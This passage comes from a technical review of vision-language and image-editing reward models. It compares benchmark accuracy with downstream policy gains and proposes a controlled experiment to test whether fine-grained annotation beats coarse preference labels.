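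Researchers often test editing on GEdit-Bench, where a vision-language model grades each edit from 0 to 10. *CheckDistill* (Cai, Gao and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen-Image-Edit with a reward model that had learned from detailed checklists, and the editor's score rose from 8.18 to 8.28. In *PreserveReward*, the score for Qwen-Image-2.1 rose from 8.86 to 8.99. But that score covers only unintended changes, and GPT-6.1 Sol did the grading, so the higher number doesn't mean a better editor.

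### Right for the wrong reason

Suppose that a benchmark pairs the four-sentence description of the woman at the bus stop with a shorter one:

> A woman with a blue umbrella waits at a bus stop in the rain, a brown dog at her feet.

The annotator prefers the short description because it gives the umbrella's colour correctly, while the long one wrongly says "red". A reward model that favours shorter text also picks the short description, which has 20 words to the other's 30. It therefore gets the same full marks for this pair as a reward model trained on span labels that detects the colour error. To distinguish the two models, a tester could compare the long description with a copy in which only "red" is changed to "blue". Both versions have 30 words, so a model can't pick the correct one by length.

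In *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained small scoring layers on top of frozen vision-language models, using true captions and copies with a planted error. On the safety and bias part of Multimodal RewardBench, the layer on a 2-billion-parameter model scored 99.8 percent, while the layer on an 8-billion-parameter model scored about 19 percent. Neither had learned anything about safety. One preferred longer answers and the other shorter ones, and length usually happened to predict the right answer in that category. With the category included, the smaller model led overall by 70.8 to 65.9 percent. On the categories that the researchers considered meaningful, the larger model led by 65.8 to 60.2 percent.

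Nearly equal scores can also hide differences between models. The same researchers trained one scoring layer on planted errors selected to be easy for CLIP to detect and another on errors selected to be hard. The layers scored 59.7 and 60.3 percent on the meaningful part of Multimodal RewardBench. On VL-RewardBench, one layer led by 6.4 points on hallucination and the other led by 6.6 points on reasoning. If one layer had been trained on coarse labels and the other on fine ones, the Multimodal RewardBench scores alone would have suggested that granularity made no difference.

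### Does a better score mean a better policy?

Many papers test one new reward model on several benchmarks and then use it to train a policy. For example, *You Only Judge Once* (2026) does this with six benchmarks. A good result shows that the reward model is useful, but testing whether benchmark accuracy predicts how much the policy improves requires training the same initial policy with each of several reward models.

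The DPO experiment in which Chen and colleagues tested VL-MDR provides such a comparison, because they repeated it with pairs chosen by six other reward models. On both policy tests, higher is better:

| Reward model that chose the pairs | Accuracy on VL-RewardBench (%) | Policy on LLaVA-Bench | Policy on MMHal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO | – | 90.3 | 3.2 |
| LLaVA-Critic | 41.2 | 100.3 | 3.9 |
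| MM-RLHF-Reward | 50.2 | 101.4 | 4.1 |
| UnifiedReward | 62.8 | 101.4 | 4.0 |
| IXC-2.5-Reward | 66.2 | 101.6 | 4.1 |
| UnifiedReward-Think | 71.5 | 101.8 | 4.2 |
| Skywork-VL Reward | 73.0 | 101.9 | 4.2 |
| VL-MDR | 73.1 | 101.9 | 4.2 |

Across the seven reward models, accuracy has a correlation of 0.92 with the policy's LLaVA-Bench score, but a large difference in accuracy can correspond to a small difference in score. MM-RLHF-Reward does no better than chance on VL-RewardBench, yet it raised the policy's score by 11.1 points. The best reward models were 23 points more accurate and raised it by 11.6.

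One likely reason is that the best and worst of several sampled answers are easier to tell apart than the pairs in a benchmark designed to be difficult. Another is that DPO may help even when the pairs are poorly chosen. Chen and colleagues didn't train on random pairs, but Li, Fan and colleagues did in a similar experiment with a different model. Before DPO, 44.6 percent of that model's captions mentioned an invented object. The rate fell to 39.0 percent with pairs chosen by their reward model and to 41.2 percent with random pairs. Random pairs therefore gave roughly 60 percent of the improvement without any judgment of which caption was better.

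Which of two reward models performs better can depend on how a developer uses them. *DT2IT-MRM* compared Skywork-VL Reward with IXC-2.5-Reward, which is about seven points less accurate on VL-RewardBench. When each chose the best of four answers from three vision-language models, Skywork-VL Reward beat IXC-2.5-Reward on eight of nine tests. When each chose pairs for DPO, IXC-2.5-Reward did better on all three tests. The DT2IT-MRM model, which was the most accurate by a large margin, came first on every test, so its lead in accuracy did carry over to both uses.

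Stronger evidence supports benchmarks. Li and colleagues cite a finding from the VL-RewardBench paper that the accuracy of generative judges correlates at more than 0.9 with how well they choose among answers to MMMU-Pro, a difficult test of knowledge and reasoning. Those judges probably varied a lot in general ability, and greater ability would raise both scores. A few points gained from better labels may not improve the choice of answers in the same way.

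In the researchers' own best-of-16 experiments, accuracy didn't predict the gain in either direction. The clearest case is a scoring layer they retrained on the policy's own outputs, labelled by automatic checks. It scored 61.5 percent on VL-RewardBench, while two layers trained on planted errors scored 66.9 and 68.2 percent. But it lowered the share of captions with an invented object by 5.1 percentage points compared with the policy's ordinary output, and the other two brought no clear improvement. The researchers used CHAIR both to label the captions and to measure the result, which favours the retrained layer. Still, the result suggests that a reward model can get better at judging the outputs it will be used to score while getting worse at judging other models' answers.

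The results for image editing are even less orderly. In *PreserveReward*, Li and colleagues trained the same editor with seven reward models. The last column below is the GEdit-Bench score for avoiding unintended changes:

| Reward model | Consistency accuracy on EditReward-Bench (%) | Trained editor |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | – | 8.86 |
| FIRM-8B | 53.7 | 8.75 |
| EditScore-72B | 58.6 | 8.73 |
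| UnifiedReward-2.0-9B | 59.0 | 8.57 |
| EditScore-7B | 59.1 | 8.93 |
| RationalRewards-8B-Edit | 65.4 | 8.47 |
| PreserveReward-9B | 80.6 | 8.95 |
| PreserveReward-27B | 84.7 | 8.99 |

Four of the seven reward models made the editor worse at preserving content it was not asked to change. Benchmark accuracy and this preservation score have a correlation of 0.54, but that depends entirely on the team's own two models. Among the other five, the correlation is −0.58, and choosing the model with the highest benchmark accuracy would have produced the worst editor by this score. Five models are too few to show that the correlation is really negative, and some of them may have improved how well the editor followed instructions, which the score does not measure.

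### What else changes with the labels

A paper that introduces finer labels usually also uses a new dataset, a newer base model and a new training method. Each of these can change the score as much as the labels do.

*BaseReward* raised accuracy on VL-RewardBench from 71.2 to 76.5 percent by replacing a single linear output layer with two layers and a different activation function, without changing the labels. That 5.3-point gain is nearly as large as the 6.3 points VL-MDR gained when it went from one score to 21, each with its own labels. VL-MDR's extra layers add about 18 million parameters, so some of its improvement may come from the added capacity rather than from scoring qualities separately.

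The base model also affects benchmark scores. Moving from Qwen2.5-VL to Qwen3-VL with the same data added 1.6 points to DT2IT-MRM's score on Multimodal RewardBench. The larger PreserveReward model, built on a different base, is 4.1 points ahead of the smaller one. When a vision-language model writes the fine labels, as Gemini 3 Pro did with the region scores for SFReward, the reward model may improve because it is learning from a better judge rather than because the labels are finer.

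*$R^2$LR* (2026), which concerns editing with a reference image, keeps most other factors fixed when it compares sources of labels. It builds 250,000 pairs from each source, fine-tunes the same base model on each set for one epoch, and tests the resulting models on 1,000 separate pairs that people scored. The same design would work for comparing levels of detail if each set took the same annotation time, rather than containing the same number of pairs.

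### A fair test

Suppose it takes an annotator one minute to choose the better of two descriptions, and three minutes to choose and also mark every false word. For 100 hours of work on each task, a developer could compare these training sets:

| Training set | Pairs | What the reward model learns from |
|---|---|---|
| Coarse | 6,000 | The choice |
| Fine | 2,000 | The choice and the marked words |
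| Collapsed | The same 2,000 | The choice, with the marks removed |

The 2,000 pairs should be a random sample of the 6,000. The same annotators should do both tasks, but nobody should see the same pair twice. All the descriptions should come from the policy that the reward model will later train.

If the coarse set gives an accuracy of 75 percent, the fine set 74 and the collapsed set 70, the marks add four points, but the time would still have been better spent on collecting more choices. Without the collapsed set, the developer would see only 75 against 74 and might conclude that the marks contain nothing useful. Training on the coarse choices for those same 2,000 pairs would also show whether marking errors makes people choose more carefully, and it needs no new annotation.

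It's better to ask annotators for their overall choice on the fine-grained form than to infer it by counting marks. Counting treats a wrong colour and an invented person as equally bad, but the annotator might think one is worse.

The fine set also needs a training method that uses the marks, so the method changes along with the labels. One way to check whether the method alone causes an improvement is to train another model with the marks moved to random words. Yu and Lu did something similar for image generators when they shuffled the attention maps between facts, and the benefit of the maps disappeared. All the models compared should have output layers of the same size and receive the same amount of tuning.

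Detecting a small difference between reward models requires a large benchmark. If two models disagree on a fifth of the pairs in VL-RewardBench, the standard error of the difference between their scores is about 1.3 points. A two-point difference would need about 2,000 pairs to reach two standard errors. Training each model several times would also show how much the result varies by chance.

Finally, evaluators should use each reward model both to select among the policy's outputs, with random selection as a baseline, and to train the policy. People who took no part in the labelling should judge the results for accuracy, completeness and overall quality. An automatic score for invented objects is not enough on its own, because a policy can improve its score by mentioning fewer objects.

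### The closest published experiments

No published experiment mentioned so far meets all of these conditions, but several meet some of them:

| Experiment | What stays the same | Coarser version | Finer version | What remains uncontrolled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TLDR | Network and texts | 86.7% accuracy | 88.2% | Planted errors, so no annotation time to compare |
| VL-MDR (Chen and colleagues) | 200,000 pairs and the base model | 64.6% | 70.8% | Labels from models, possibly a larger output layer |
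| *PreserveReward* | 12,231 scored edits and the base model | 67.3% | 80.6% | Detail from close-up crops, not from finer labels |
| SFReward | Edited images | 0.699 | 0.760 | Many extra judgments by Gemini 3 Pro |
| RLHF-V | Base model, responses and corrections | 84 of 146 responses with a hallucination | 81 of 146 | The coarser version still trains on the corrected text |
| Collins and colleagues | Images, with costs compared | Better at predicting ratings | Worse | Attribute labels from models, overall ratings from people |

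TLDR has the cleanest comparison of labels, and its gain is small. VL-MDR's experiment separates more of the possible causes because it includes a version with 21 scores but no labels for them. However, its policy test used only the full model. Chen and colleagues could also have chosen DPO pairs with their single-score version, which would have shown whether the six-point difference in accuracy affected the policy.

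RLHF-V comes closest to comparing fine-grained annotations with the same annotations collapsed into coarse preferences, because it also tests ordinary DPO, which discards the record of which words changed. But even the model trained with ordinary DPO learned from pairs that differ in only a few words, so the small gain from giving the changed words more weight doesn't measure the full effect of the corrections.

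PreserveReward has the largest gain, which comes from close-up images rather than finer human labels. During training, a copy of the model that can see matching close-ups of both pictures guides the one that sees only the whole pictures. The result suggests that some of the benefit of region labels might come from having a model look more closely.

Much of the fair test needs no new annotation. In MM-RLHF and RichHF-18K, annotators gave both detailed and overall judgments of the same outputs. With either dataset, researchers could train one reward model on all the judgments and another on the overall judgments alone, then train a policy with each. They would need new annotation only for the larger coarse set that annotators could have produced in the time the detailed set took.
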